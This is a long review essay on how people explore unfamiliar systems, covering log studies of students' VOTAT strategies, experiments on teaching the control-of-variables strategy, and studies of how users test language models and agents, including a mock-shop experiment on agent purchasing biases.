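The published counts also seem to be incomplete. If 666 students each tested three inputs separately, they ran at least 1,998 trials, but the counts of consecutive actions allow at most 1,219. The overall success rates do not depend on these counts, but the finding about when students drew their arrows does. Drawing each arrow as soon as there is evidence for it is still sensible, but this study is weak support for that advice.

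Molnár and Csapó think that exploring and interpreting depend on different abilities. Planning a set of tests requires thinking through combinations of settings, while drawing the diagram requires inferring a general rule from particular results, and some students may be able to do the first but not the second. Molnár and Csapó also cite a 2008 study by Deanna Kuhn and colleagues in which 91 sixth-graders had to estimate the combined effect of five variables. Most treated only one or two as possible causes.

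Students can also fail to control a system after they have learned its structure, or even after being told it. Ruby and colleagues tested German students in Grades 10 and 11, who saw the correct diagram before they had to bring each system to its targets. In a task about three kinds of fuel for a moped, 72% had drawn the right diagram, but only 33% reached the targets. In a task about three colors of game chips, the figures were 70% and 31%. On the easiest task, with two syrups and the sweetness of a lemonade, 74% drew the right diagram and 89% reached the target. That task has only one output, so a student can add syrup until the drink is sweet enough, whereas with two or three outputs, correcting one can easily upset another. *Exploring complex problem-solving in Vietnamese students* reports a similar weakness among 589 undergraduates, who tended to do better at exploring than at applying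 what they had learned.

### Repeated tests and no-change trials

In a system that always responds in the same way, repeating a test gives no new information. One might therefore expect the best explorers to run each test once and stop. Ruby and colleagues checked this with 469 of the German students and five tasks without autonomous change. They counted how many steps each student took beyond one isolated test per input, and a latent class analysis produced four groups:

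- About 30% rarely or never tested every input in isolation.
- About 30% did so on nearly every task but usually took at least seven extra steps.
- About 12% did not do so on the first two tasks but did on the last two.
- About 30% did so from the start and took fewer and fewer extra steps, until about half of them used the bare minimum on the last task.

As expected, the students who did not test systematically had the lowest scores for both intelligence and problem solving. But the students who took many extra steps solved as many problems as those who learned to do without them, and had higher intelligence scores. Ruby and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The students who started testing systematically only on later tasks solved fewer problems than either of these groups. This is not surprising, because the score covered all five tasks and they had explored the first two badly.

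The instructions did not tell students which types of effect to expect, so the extra steps were probably worthwhile. Repeating a test is a reasonable way to find out whether a system always responds in the same way, and students had 180 seconds for each task. The researchers coded the repeats as inefficient only because they already knew how the system worked.

Other studies also suggest that checking does no harm. Eichmann and colleagues (2020) analyzed PISA logs from 30,098 students on two kinds of task. Double-checking and doing the minimum were both associated with success, while guessing and exploring irrelevant parts of the task were associated with failure. In studies that only count steps, fewer steps were sometimes associated with better performance and sometimes with worse. This is to be expected if careful checking and aimless clicking both raise the count.

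No-change trials matter most in systems that change by themselves, which Molnár and Csapó and Ruby and colleagues all left out of their analyses. Using logs from some of the same German students, Weise, Sparfeldt and Greiff (2022) conclude in *Focusing on dynamics promotes students' performance in complex problem solving* that attention to a system's own changes improves performance. In an earlier log study, *Exploring Multiple Goals Balancing in Complex Problem Solving Based on Log Data*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2019) found that good problem solvers often watched the system without changing anything and intervened moderately often, while poor ones either did little or intervened all the time. These studies agree with the laboratory evidence for watching and waiting, but we cannot tell from logs alone whether watching caused the good solvers' better performance.

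### Links to intelligence

Students who explore systematically tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Ruby and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between intelligence and useful exploration strategies ranges from 0.17 to 0.64. A review of many studies found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and overall performance on problems that require exploration, but some studies with broad intelligence tests and reliable problem sets found correlations of 0.69 to 0.85.

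These figures leave it unclear whether the problems measure anything that an intelligence test does not. At a correlation of 0.43, intelligence accounts for less than a fifth of the differences in performance, while at 0.85 it accounts for nearly three quarters. The higher figures come from better measurements, so they deserve more weight. The logs are still useful because, unlike an intelligence score, they can show a teacher what a student is doing wrong. An earlier analysis of the German data found that more intelligent students used VOTAT more, and that this helped to explain why they solved more problems. If that is right, students who don't discover the strategy themselves might benefit from being taught it.

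### Whether small systems are too simple

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small artificial systems, and some psychologists doubt that these have much to do with complex problems. In *Complex Problem Solving: What It Is and What It Is Not* (2017), Dietrich Dörner and Joachim Funke, who helped to found the field, argue that small systems with known solutions leave out the unclear, conflicting goals and emotional strain of real complex problems. Funke had proposed MicroDYN with Samuel Greiff, but *When Less Is Less* (2017), which he wrote with Andreas Fischer and Daniel Holt, argues that solving multiple simple problems is not complex problem solving.

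Ren and colleagues give an example of what the small systems miss. In one PISA task, students had to buy the cheapest ticket for two subway trips from a machine that offered 24 types of ticket. Concession tickets were cheaper, but students who tried to buy one found that none were available, so the goal of paying less conflicted with the goal of getting a ticket. Of the 3,201 students in the analysis, 63% succeeded. One group of 152 students kept pursuing the lowest price and largely ignored which tickets were available, and only 18% of them succeeded. MicroDYN could not have identified this weakness, because its goals are clear and do not conflict in this way.

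Defenders of small systems reply that the large simulations were poor tests. Ruby and colleagues, who include Greiff, argue that a few bad moves at the start of a large simulation can spoil a participant's whole score. A set of short tasks gives everyone several fresh starts and can range from easy to hard. The scores are also reasonably reliable, with coefficients between 0.71 and 0.95 in the studies Ruby and colleagues cite, and they correlate with school grades.

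This is a good answer to the complaint that small systems are worse tests, but not to the complaint that they test something else. A vocabulary test is also reliable and correlated with school grades, so these properties don't show that small and large systems test the same thing. Giving the same people both kinds of system would provide better evidence. Schoppek and Fischer's experiment did something like this, and found that practice on MicroDYN improved performance on Dynamis2, which suggests that the two tasks share some skills. But Dynamis2 is also a laboratory system with only a few variables and clear goals. MicroDYN logs are therefore good evidence of whether students can find the structure of a small system with additive effects, but much weaker evidence of how they would manage a simulated town like Lohhausen.

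## Experiments on teaching the strategy

Almost a third of the Hungarian students in Grades 8–12 never tested an input in isolation. Researchers cannot tell from logs whether these students would have learned more if they had been taught to do so. They can find out through teaching experiments, in which they choose at random who gets the lesson. Most of these experiments come from science education and teach children to vary one thing at a time (VOTAT). The experiments usually measure whether children can make a fair comparison, in which only the variable being tested differs.

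### Ramps, springs and sinking objects

Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, tested a short lesson that many later studies have adapted. They worked with 87 children aged 7 to 10 at two private schools in Pennsylvania, using three sets of equipment: balls on ramps, stretching springs, and objects sinking in water. Each set had four variables with two values each. The ramps, for example, varied in slope (steep or shallow), surface (rough or smooth), length of run (long or short), and type of ball (golf or rubber). The experimenter named the variables and told the child which one to test, and the child set up two ramps to compare.

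The study had four steps:

1. Each child made comparisons with one set of equipment, which showed how well they did without teaching.
2. About a third of the children, chosen at random, got the lesson. The experimenter showed them fair and confounded comparisons, asked them to judge each one, and explained the answer.
3. All the children made more comparisons with the same equipment, including tests of a variable that the lesson had not covered.
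4. About a week later, they made comparisons with the other two sets.

The experimenter also asked the taught children why they had set up each comparison as they did, and whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. One untaught group got the same questions and the other got none. Both untaught groups made extra comparisons to make up for the time the taught children spent on the lesson.

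The taught children made fair comparisons 34% of the time before the lesson and 65% afterwards. With new equipment a week later, they still did so 61% and 64% of the time. Neither untaught group improved significantly. Chen and Klahr argue that children can't tell from the result that a comparison was unfair, because one ball still rolls farther than the other and the child seems to have an answer.

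Many of the taught children still had trouble. Excluding children who were perfect from the start, 12 of 27 taught children made at least seven fair comparisons out of eight in the second week, compared with 6 of 27 who had only answered questions and 3 of 24 who had done neither.

Older children gained more:

| | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparisons before any teaching | 26% | 34% | 48% |
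| Taught children clearly better with new equipment a week later | no | yes | yes |
| At least 13 of 15 right on a written test seven months later | not tested | 40% | 79% |
| The same, for classmates who had not taken part | not tested | 22% | 15% |

In the second week, the second graders who had been taught the strategy made fair comparisons 35% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had only answered questions. But only the taught children mentioned controlling variables, in 35% of trials. They apparently remembered the rule but had trouble applying it to new equipment.

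The written test asked children to judge comparisons about topics such as growing plants and baking cookies. The result for fourth graders is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the study because parents had volunteered the children who took part, who may already have differed from their classmates.

At one school, Chen and Klahr also asked the children what effect each variable had, both before and after they experimented. Only the taught children improved significantly, although the difference in improvement between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.093). This is modest evidence that learning to make fair comparisons also helps children learn how a system works.

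### The average effect

Schwichow, Croker and colleagues (2016), in *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy*, combined 72 teaching experiments with 5,355 students in total. They measured the effect of each lesson as

g = (average score of taught students − average score of untaught students) / standard deviation

The mean effect was 0.61 standard deviations (g = 0.61, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.69). The standard deviation measures how widely the students' scores are spread. On a test where untaught students average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, taught students would average about 56. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student would do better than about 73% of untaught students.

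This figure leaves out 11 comparisons with extreme results, and including them raises the mean to 0.77. The effect also varied a lot between studies, from slightly negative to very large, so Schwichow and colleagues looked for features of the teaching that might explain the differences:

| Feature of the teaching | Mean effect with it | Mean effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive conflict | 0.80 | 0.53 |
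| Demonstrations of good experiments | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Feedback on practice tasks | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| An explicit rule for fair comparisons | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Practice with real or simulated experiments | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Only the differences for cognitive conflict and demonstrations are statistically significant. Cognitive conflict here means getting students to notice that a comparison cannot answer the question. In a 1976 study, a teacher tested which of two balls bounced higher by dropping them from different heights, and kept making unfair comparisons until the students saw the problem.

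All but one of the studies that used cognitive conflict also used demonstrations, so the meta-analysis cannot separate their effects. The studies also differed in many other ways. Including both features in a lesson is therefore reasonable, but the evidence that they caused the larger effects is weak. The same caution applies to the finding that explicit rules made no difference.

Schwichow and colleagues found no relation between the effect of the teaching and the students' age or the length of the teaching, which ranged from 25 minutes to 35 hours. Chen and Klahr did find differences between grades, but every taught child in their study got the same lesson. The two results are compatible because lessons for different ages may differ in ways that hide the effect of age.

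The type of test did matter. The mean effect was 0.74 on tests with real equipment, 0.52 on multiple-choice tests, and 0.42 on tests with experiments on a computer. Schwichow and colleagues suggest that software limits what students can do, which makes it easier for untaught students to get the right answer. For exploring simulated systems such as MicroDYN, 0.42 is probably the best guide.

### One lesson or ten weeks of practice

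*The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (Klahr and Nigam, 2004) tested whether children understand a method better if they discover it themselves, as many educators believe. The study used the same kind of ramps with 112 third and fourth graders. Half of the children watched an experimenter set up good and bad comparisons and explain them. The other half continued to experiment on their own, without guidance or feedback. Among the 104 children who did not already know the strategy, 40 of the 52 who were taught it (77%) then made at least three fair comparisons out of four, compared with 12 of the 52 who experimented on their own (23%).

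A week later, the children criticized two science-fair posters made by older pupils, one about whether holes in a Ping-Pong ball affect how far it flies and the other about whether boys or girls have better memories. Children who had mastered fair comparisons through the lesson made 12.5 valid criticisms on average, and those who had mastered them through discovery made 13.8. Children who had not mastered them made 8.2 and 9.1, respectively. Klahr and Nigam conclude that it matters whether children master the strategy but not how they do so.

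The experiment gives strong evidence that the lesson taught children to make fair comparisons, but much weaker evidence that it made them better critics. The children who mastered the strategy may have been better at science already, which would also explain their better criticisms. Comparing everyone in the two randomly assigned groups is safer. The published scores imply averages of 11.5 criticisms for the taught group and 10.2 for the discovery group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

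Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, objected that one session is too short to judge discovery. They followed three groups of 15 fourth graders. One group spent 12 sessions over 10 weeks on problems that required controlling variables. The second had a lesson before the same practice, and the third had only the lesson. Dean and Kuhn conclude that direct instruction is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning and retaining the strategy.

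The two results are compatible because Klahr and Nigam measured what children could do minutes after a lesson, while Dean and Kuhn measured what they were still doing weeks later. In Dean and Kuhn's study, the children who practiced also spent far more time on the task than those who only had the lesson. With 15 children in each group, the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from adding a lesson to the practice.

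A much larger trial tested the combination over a few days. In 2010, Robert Lorch and colleagues reported on fourth-grade classes in Kentucky that they had randomly assigned to a lesson, to experiments in small groups, or to both. What Works Clearinghouse (2012), in its *WWC Review of the Report "Learning the Control of Variables Strategy"*, analyzed the results from 36 classes. The pupils judged whether each of 15 comparisons was good or bad, and their average scores were as follows:

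| | Experiments only | Lesson only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools, a day after the teaching | 8.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| All schools, five months later | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Lower-achieving schools, a day after | 7.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Higher-achieving schools, a day after | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.4 |

Pupils who had both did best, though they also spent more time on the subject than those who had only the lesson. The differences lasted five months, which is good evidence that even brief teaching can have a lasting effect. But the scores were low. Guessing on the 15 comparisons would score 7.5 on average, and calling them all bad would score 9, because nine were bad.

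Klahr and Nigam deliberately used extreme forms of both kinds of teaching. *Two groups of scholars revive the debate over inquiry vs direct instruction*, in The Hechinger Report, reports that the difference in practice can be as small as whether the teacher explains a procedure before students try it or guides them while they work it out. For someone who wants to learn VOTAT, the evidence favors a short explanation followed by plenty of practice.

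### Simpler and shorter lessons

The weaker results in lower-achieving schools suggest that the lesson may be too demanding for some pupils. Lorch, Lorch and colleagues (2020) tried to make it easier in *Oversimplifying Teaching of the Control of Variables Strategy*. In their first experiment, 130 fourth graders from low-achieving schools learned about ramps with either the usual four variables or only two. Some also got a booklet for planning their comparisons.

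The pupils who learned with two variables made fewer fair comparisons, averaging 1.92 out of four, compared with 2.66 for those who learned with four variables. On a written test about other topics, 14% of the two-variable group reached mastery, compared with 29% of the four-variable group. The booklet made no significant difference. Lorch and colleagues suggest that children who see only two variables may learn that one has to change and the other has to stay the same, and so not know what to do with a third.

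A second experiment, with 82 pupils, tested a simpler procedure. In the usual lesson, pupils consider each variable in turn and decide whether it should be the same on both ramps. In the simpler version, they make the two ramps identical and then change the variable they want to test. Pupils who learned the simpler procedure again did worse on the written test. Their scores rose from 50% to 64%, while the others' rose from 48% to 74%. They also seemed to do worse at setting up the ramps, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

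The simpler procedure works well for making a fair comparison, and pressing Reset and moving one slider in MicroDYN is much the same. But pupils who learned the simpler procedure were worse at noticing when a comparison changed only one variable, but the wrong one. They seem to have learned what a fair comparison looks like without fully understanding its purpose.

Other researchers have reduced the teaching time needed per pupil rather than simplifying the lesson. Toth, Klahr and Chen (2000), in *Bridging Research and Practice*, adapted it for whole classes, with pupils working in groups and recording their ramp setups on worksheets. The fourth graders improved considerably. Morris, Cason and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the control-of-variables strategy during an informal science lesson on popping popcorn*, fitted 5 to 10 minutes of teaching into a half-hour cooking demonstration. All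 307 pupils, in Grades 3 to 5, saw the demonstration, but only some classes discussed how to design a good experiment about popcorn. Those classes were better at recognizing good experiments afterwards. This is encouraging for such a short lesson, but recognizing a good experiment is easier than designing one.

### From named variables to unfamiliar systems

Children in most of these studies had much less to work out than someone facing an opaque system. The experimenter usually told them what the variables were, what values each could take, and which one to test. Chen and Klahr suggest that this help may explain why even the untaught children in their study did better than older children in studies where pupils chose their own questions. Someone with an unmarked heating controller has to find out what can be changed, and may overlook influences such as the weather or a hidden timer.

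Schwichow and colleagues found that lessons were about as effective on tests where students had to identify the variables themselves as on tests that named them. But these were school tasks with at most five variables, which students could find by looking at the equipment or reading the question.

Deciding what to ask is also a skill. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?*, Kuhn and Dean (2005) suggested that low-performing sixth graders investigate one factor at a time. This made the pupils more likely to hold the other factors constant, although they had not been told to. Some pupils may therefore change every factor because they want to learn about all of them at once, and a clearer question may help them as much as a lesson on method.

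The ramps also don't require some skills that matter in other systems. A child can compare two ramps side by side, and neither ramp changes by itself or is affected by the previous ball. Someone exploring a single system that drifts also needs trials in which they change nothing, and may have to test combinations of inputs, but a lesson on changing one variable doesn't cover either skill.

Most of this evidence also comes from children. Only 12% of the comparisons in the meta-analysis involved students over 15, so it is weak evidence about training adults at work. Adults do not master the strategy simply by practicing. According to Chen and Klahr, *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* (Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues, 1995) reported that fewer than 75% of adults' conclusions were valid even after 20 sessions over 10 weeks, compared with under 25% of fourth graders' conclusions. Adults who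 have learned the strategy may also stop using it when they have a specific result to achieve, as students did in Vollmeyer's tank experiment.

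## How people test AI systems in practice

Researchers have studied how people test AI models by watching users at work, analyzing their logs and asking about their habits. Few of these studies set out to classify exploration strategies, so their evidence about strategy is often indirect.

### Testing as problems come up

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, asked ten people to build a tutorial chatbot with a tool called BotDesigner. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early language model. Participants didn't need to program and only had to write a prompt, the written instructions given to a model. Four of the ten were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of one of the researchers.

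BotDesigner had a feature for checking how well a prompt worked across different conversations, but none of the ten participants used it. They dealt with problems as they came up and tended to draw general conclusions from single examples. This is risky with a system whose answers vary. If a chatbot skips a step in half of its conversations, a designer who changes the prompt and tries it once has a 50% chance of seeing the problem disappear, even if the change did nothing.

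The study is small and its model is long out of date. It also can't show whether people ignored the testing feature because they saw no need for it or because they were new to the tool.

More recent evidence comes from people who test models regularly. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them with a technical background, about what they do when they try out a model:

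| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 74% |
| Compare the outputs of different models | 65% |
| Give vague instructions on purpose | 45% |
| Run the same prompt again | 39% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 39% |

When asked whether they had a regular set of prompts or tasks for new models, 51% of respondents said they improvised, 35% had a partially consistent set and 10% had a consistent one. Users without a consistent set change both the model and the questions when they try a new model, so they cannot tell which change improved the answers.

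These figures probably overstate how carefully the average user tests. The volunteers responded to social media posts about testing AI, and 92% used AI tools every day. The survey also asked what people typically do, not how often they do it, so the 39% could include someone who only occasionally runs a prompt twice.

### What prompt logs show

Logs are better evidence of how people test AI systems than their recollections are. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (Desmond and Brachman, 2024) analyzed logs of 57 sessions on a platform where IBM employees develop prompts. Sessions typically lasted about 40 minutes and contained 1,523 edits in total. People most often edited the context, meaning the examples, documents and questions included in the prompt. The next most common edits were to the task description, and then to labels, such as a heading that marks where the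 input begins.

In 78% of cases, users edited one part of the prompt before running it again. In the other 22%, they made multiple changes, with an average of 2.29. But about a fifth of all edits also came with a change to the model or its settings. If such changes were equally common with single and multiple edits, about 62% of edits changed only one thing.

Unlike moving one slider, a single edit to a prompt can change several things at once. Rewriting a task description, for example, may make it longer, more polite and more specific. Multiple edits are even harder to interpret, because 45% of them changed both the context and an instruction. If the output improves after such an edit, the new instruction may be better or the new document may be easier.

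Researchers can learn more about strategy from school log files than from records of prompt edits. Molnár and Csapó knew every input and the correct diagram, so they could code each step by what a student could learn from it. Desmond and Brachman instead compared each version of a prompt with the one before and coded which part changed and how. Their codes record what a user did but not whether the user could have learned anything from the result. Coding prompt edits also takes more judgment than coding slider movements, because coders have to decide whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing. The two researchers agreed on only 70% of their codes in a trial set.

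The sample also can't show how often people repeat a test. Desmond and Brachman chose sessions with at least 20 prompts in which at least 75% of the runs followed an edit, so they left out sessions with many reruns of the same prompt. They also dropped sessions in which people tried many sample prompts rather than working towards one task, which may have excluded some of the most curious explorers on the platform.

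About 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one. Desmond and Brachman suggest that users may have forgotten what they had already tried or were unsure what would help. However, undoing a change that did not help is also good practice. If the IBM users had always done this, like the engineer in Frey and Wang's procedure, the 11% would mean that nearly nine out of ten changes were improvements, which is hard to believe. More likely, they usually left a disappointing change in place or rewrote it, so later edits tested an increasingly cluttered prompt.

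Users rolled back 40% of their edits to prompt instructions about what the model should do when it doesn't know the answer, compared with 8–9% of edits to the context or the task. They may have found that changing those instructions had no effect or an unwelcome one. The logs do not include users' reasons or any notes they kept elsewhere.

### Revising without an answer key

In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) measured whether all this editing improves a prompt, using PromptingSheet, a spreadsheet tool they had built. Twenty people, most of them graduate students who used language models every day, wrote prompts that told GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about the coronavirus on a five-point scale. They looked at the model's ratings, revised the prompt, and repeated this at least four times. They rated 50 tweets themselves only after they had finished revising,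 which gave the researchers an answer key based on each person's own judgment.

On average, the first prompt agreed with its writer on 54.2% of the tweets and the fourth revision on 55.3%, a gain of about half a tweet out of 50. Nine people's prompts improved, ten got worse and one was unchanged.

He and colleagues call the process unreliable. The results clearly show that the revisions brought little benefit on average, but they are weaker evidence that half of the participants made their prompts worse. With only 50 tweets in the answer key, some scores would rise and others fall by chance even if the revisions made no difference. However, participants' standards could shift as they worked, and the answer key reflected their final standards. This should have favored their later prompts, which makes the lack of progress more striking.

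The tool also made it easy to introduce a confound. When a user drew a new sample of tweets, it replaced the old one, except for tweets the user had marked to keep. A user who revised the prompt and drew a new sample had therefore changed two things at once.

Ten participants saw 10 tweets in each round and ten saw 50. Prompts improved for three people in the first group and six in the second. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect statistically. If a prompt is right 55% of the time, its score will typically be off by about 16 percentage points on 10 tweets and 7 points on 50. Ten tweets are therefore too few to reveal a modest improvement.

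Explanations from the model did not seem to help. Prompts improved for 7 of the 12 people who worked without explanations and only 2 of the 8 who read them. The groups were small, and the comparison was not fully random, because the researchers moved two people who had chosen not to use the explanations into the group without them.

### Tools for comparing prompts

Software can do some of the work of a controlled test. According to He and colleagues, ChainForge lets users test hypotheses about how models respond to prompts, promptfoo shows the outputs of several prompts in a grid, and PromptAid tracks how accuracy changes from one version of a prompt to the next. A grid is well suited to varying one thing at a time (VOTAT) because the user can run two versions of a prompt on the same inputs and compare the results side by side instead of from memory. Desmond and Brachman also suggest letting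 users disable part of a prompt without deleting it, so that parts could be turned on and off like switches.

What people learn from these tools is much less clear. He et al. point out that most are designed for users who already have correct answers to compare with, which many users do not. Experience with BotDesigner also suggests that people may not use a testing feature even when one is available. PromptingSheet's designers measured the results but did not compare the tool with an ordinary chat window, so their study cannot show whether it helped.

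Side-by-side comparisons can also mislead someone who uses only one wording. Itzhak and colleagues took standard programming problems and had a model rewrite them in the style of different users. Other models then judged which of two answers each user would prefer. For a simulated beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and in 77% with the beginner's wording. With rewrites not tailored to the user, the figure was 6%. The judges were not real beginners, so the exact percentages mean little, but a comparison evidently needs to include requests written the way the user would write them.

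### Judging a model from a few answers

Nobody can test a model on everything it might have to do, so users have to generalize from a few answers. Some choose their tests with this in mind. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied 21 members of a local chess club, from novices to advanced players. Each played a full game with an AI partner, after practicing on four positions. On every turn, one partner chose the type of piece to move and the other chose the move, and the player decided who did which. The players knew that their partner was an AI but not how strong it was. (It played at the level of an intermediate club player throughout.)

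In interviews afterwards, some players said they had tested the AI on turns with an obvious move. One let it choose the piece "to see if it knows to move" a piece that was under threat. The researchers recorded 1,167 moves and 405 changes of role but did not count how many of these were tests. The study therefore shows that some people deliberately test an AI partner, but not how common this is or whether it helps them.

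A test that uses an obvious move is easy to grade but usually not very informative. Suppose a strong partner would find the move 99% of the time and a weak one 90%. A player who thinks the two equally likely and then sees the partner succeed will be only 52% sure that it is strong. The expected information gain is about 0.03 bits. A harder move, which a strong partner finds 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, would give about 0.19 bits. But the player has to know the right move to grade the answer, which limits how hard a test can be. Users of AI models have the same problem when they ask about subjects they don't know well.

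A failure on an easy test is much more informative. With the same numbers, the player's confidence that the partner is strong would drop from 50% to 9%. Several players did change their minds after a few bad moves. One began limiting the AI's options after an early move lost a knight. Another became convinced that the AI was deliberately playing worse as the game went on, although its strength never changed. A partner that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes make several in a row, and a player who sees each position only once cannot easily tell bad luck from a real decline.

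Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such generalizations on a larger scale. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, then asked again about the first. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. In a statistical model based on the responses, the average probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. People who expect a model to be right should learn more from seeing it fail, so this difference is not necessarily a bias.

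People can still generalize badly from a model's answers. The language model Llama-2 correctly answered a question about which position a soccer player ended up in after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question, but it got that one wrong. If a person had answered the first question correctly, that would have been good evidence that they had the skill to answer the second.

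Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. The match was best for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, when relying on a wrong answer was no worse than passing up a right one. When relying on a wrong answer was much worse, GPT-4 came last. The researchers conclude that capable models can make people overconfident. This is plausible, but the difference was very small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. All eight models are also old. People did not choose the questions themselves, so the study cannot show whether they would have found the weaknesses by testing.

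### Users of agents

An agent takes many steps after each instruction, so a user has fewer chances to see what a change in the instruction does. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. None had used an agent before, but most used chatbots often. They had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, and thought aloud while working.

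Participants did not know how much detail an agent needed, so they guessed hesitantly, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Some gave only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others put everything into one long prompt to keep the agent from going wrong. Participants learned what the agents could do mainly from their output, and their conclusions were incomplete and tied to particular tasks.

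When the result was poor, several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for corrections. Starting again can be a good test because it clears away the earlier conversation. But someone who also rewrites the whole prompt will not learn which part of the old one caused the problem.

Failures were especially hard to interpret. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one technical error, and Operator often froze without an error message. Some participants blamed the website, while others blamed their computer's security settings or themselves. They could have checked some of these explanations, for example by trying another website, but they had a task to finish and little time. One participant wondered whether Manus would work faster if its progress reports were hidden. Running the same task with and without the reports would have provided some evidence, though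 the agent's speed probably varies between runs.

A wrong belief about an agent can have serious consequences. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files on a project's ignore list, which tells other software what to leave out of the shared code. If the belief is wrong, the agent may send passwords or other private data to an outside company. To test this, the programmer could put a harmless file on the list and ask the agent what the file contains. A correct answer would disprove the belief, but a refusal would not prove it, because the agent might still read the file during another task.

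### Why people test this way

Many users in these studies improvised, often changed more than one thing at a time, and drew conclusions from few examples. The studies don't establish why, but one likely reason is that users had a task to finish. In Vollmeyer's tank experiment, students who were given a target used VOTAT less. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from other systems, because none of the studies of AI users compared people who had a task with people who only wanted to learn how the system worked. Researchers could test it by asking half of a group to write a good prompt and the other half to find out what each part of a prompt does.

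Another suggestion is that people treat an AI model like a person. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that their participants expected the chatbot to respond to instructions as a human would. This could discourage testing, because most people wouldn't ask a colleague the same question five times or expect a comma to change the answer. The chess players who suspected their partner of losing on purpose also fit this explanation. The IBM users fit it less well, because their most common type of edit barely changed the prompt's meaning, if at all, and some changed only capital letters or punctuation. People who work with prompts regularly have apparently learned that a model can react to details that a person would ignore.

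The difficulty of repeating runs is probably part of the explanation, but its importance depends on the system. On the IBM platform, the median time between one run and the next was 32 seconds, so repeating a prompt two or three times would have taken very little time. But reliably telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 199 runs of each version, which is three and a half hours of work by hand at 32 seconds a run. If an agent took ten minutes for each run, the same comparison would take 66 hours. Some tasks, such as booking a flight or sending an email, also have consequences each time the agent does them, so the user cannot simply run them again.

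## Controlled experiments on AI agents

A person testing an agent by hand can rarely run it enough times to learn much. A program can run it thousands of times, shuffle the inputs at random, and record every result.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that such work is behavioral science. They distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for wording that works, from prompt science, which varies prompts in a structured way to test a falsifiable claim. One of their examples is a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A controlled comparison showed that GPT-4 had trouble encoding messages this way, even though it could decode them.

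Holtzman and Tan also think that language models are easier to study than people. They write that the models "do not suffer from observer effects", and that researchers can make them almost deterministic and run many experiments on the same subject in parallel. The last claim is clearly right, and the shopping experiments of 2025 depended on it, but the other two have held up less well.

### A shop with eight products

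Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and let AI agents buy from it. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. Its instructions were to choose one that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, so each model made nearly 4,000 choices. They varied the following at random:

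- the position of every product;
- its price, which they multiplied by a random factor (between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time);
- its rating, which they moved up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars;
- its number of reviews;
- the labels, with "Sponsored" on one to four products, "Overall Pick" on one, and a warning that only a few were left on another.

The random changes were almost independent, so the experiment works like a factorial design rather than a change-all design, and every choice helps to estimate every effect.

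The researchers gave each product a score U, which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is then

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the "Overall Pick" label added 0.802, which multiplies the odds by 2.23. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and the label raises them to 0.248, which is a chance of 19.9%. The estimates imply the following for a product that starts at 10%:

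| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Warning that few are left | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

(The effect of the warning is statistically clear only for Gemini.)

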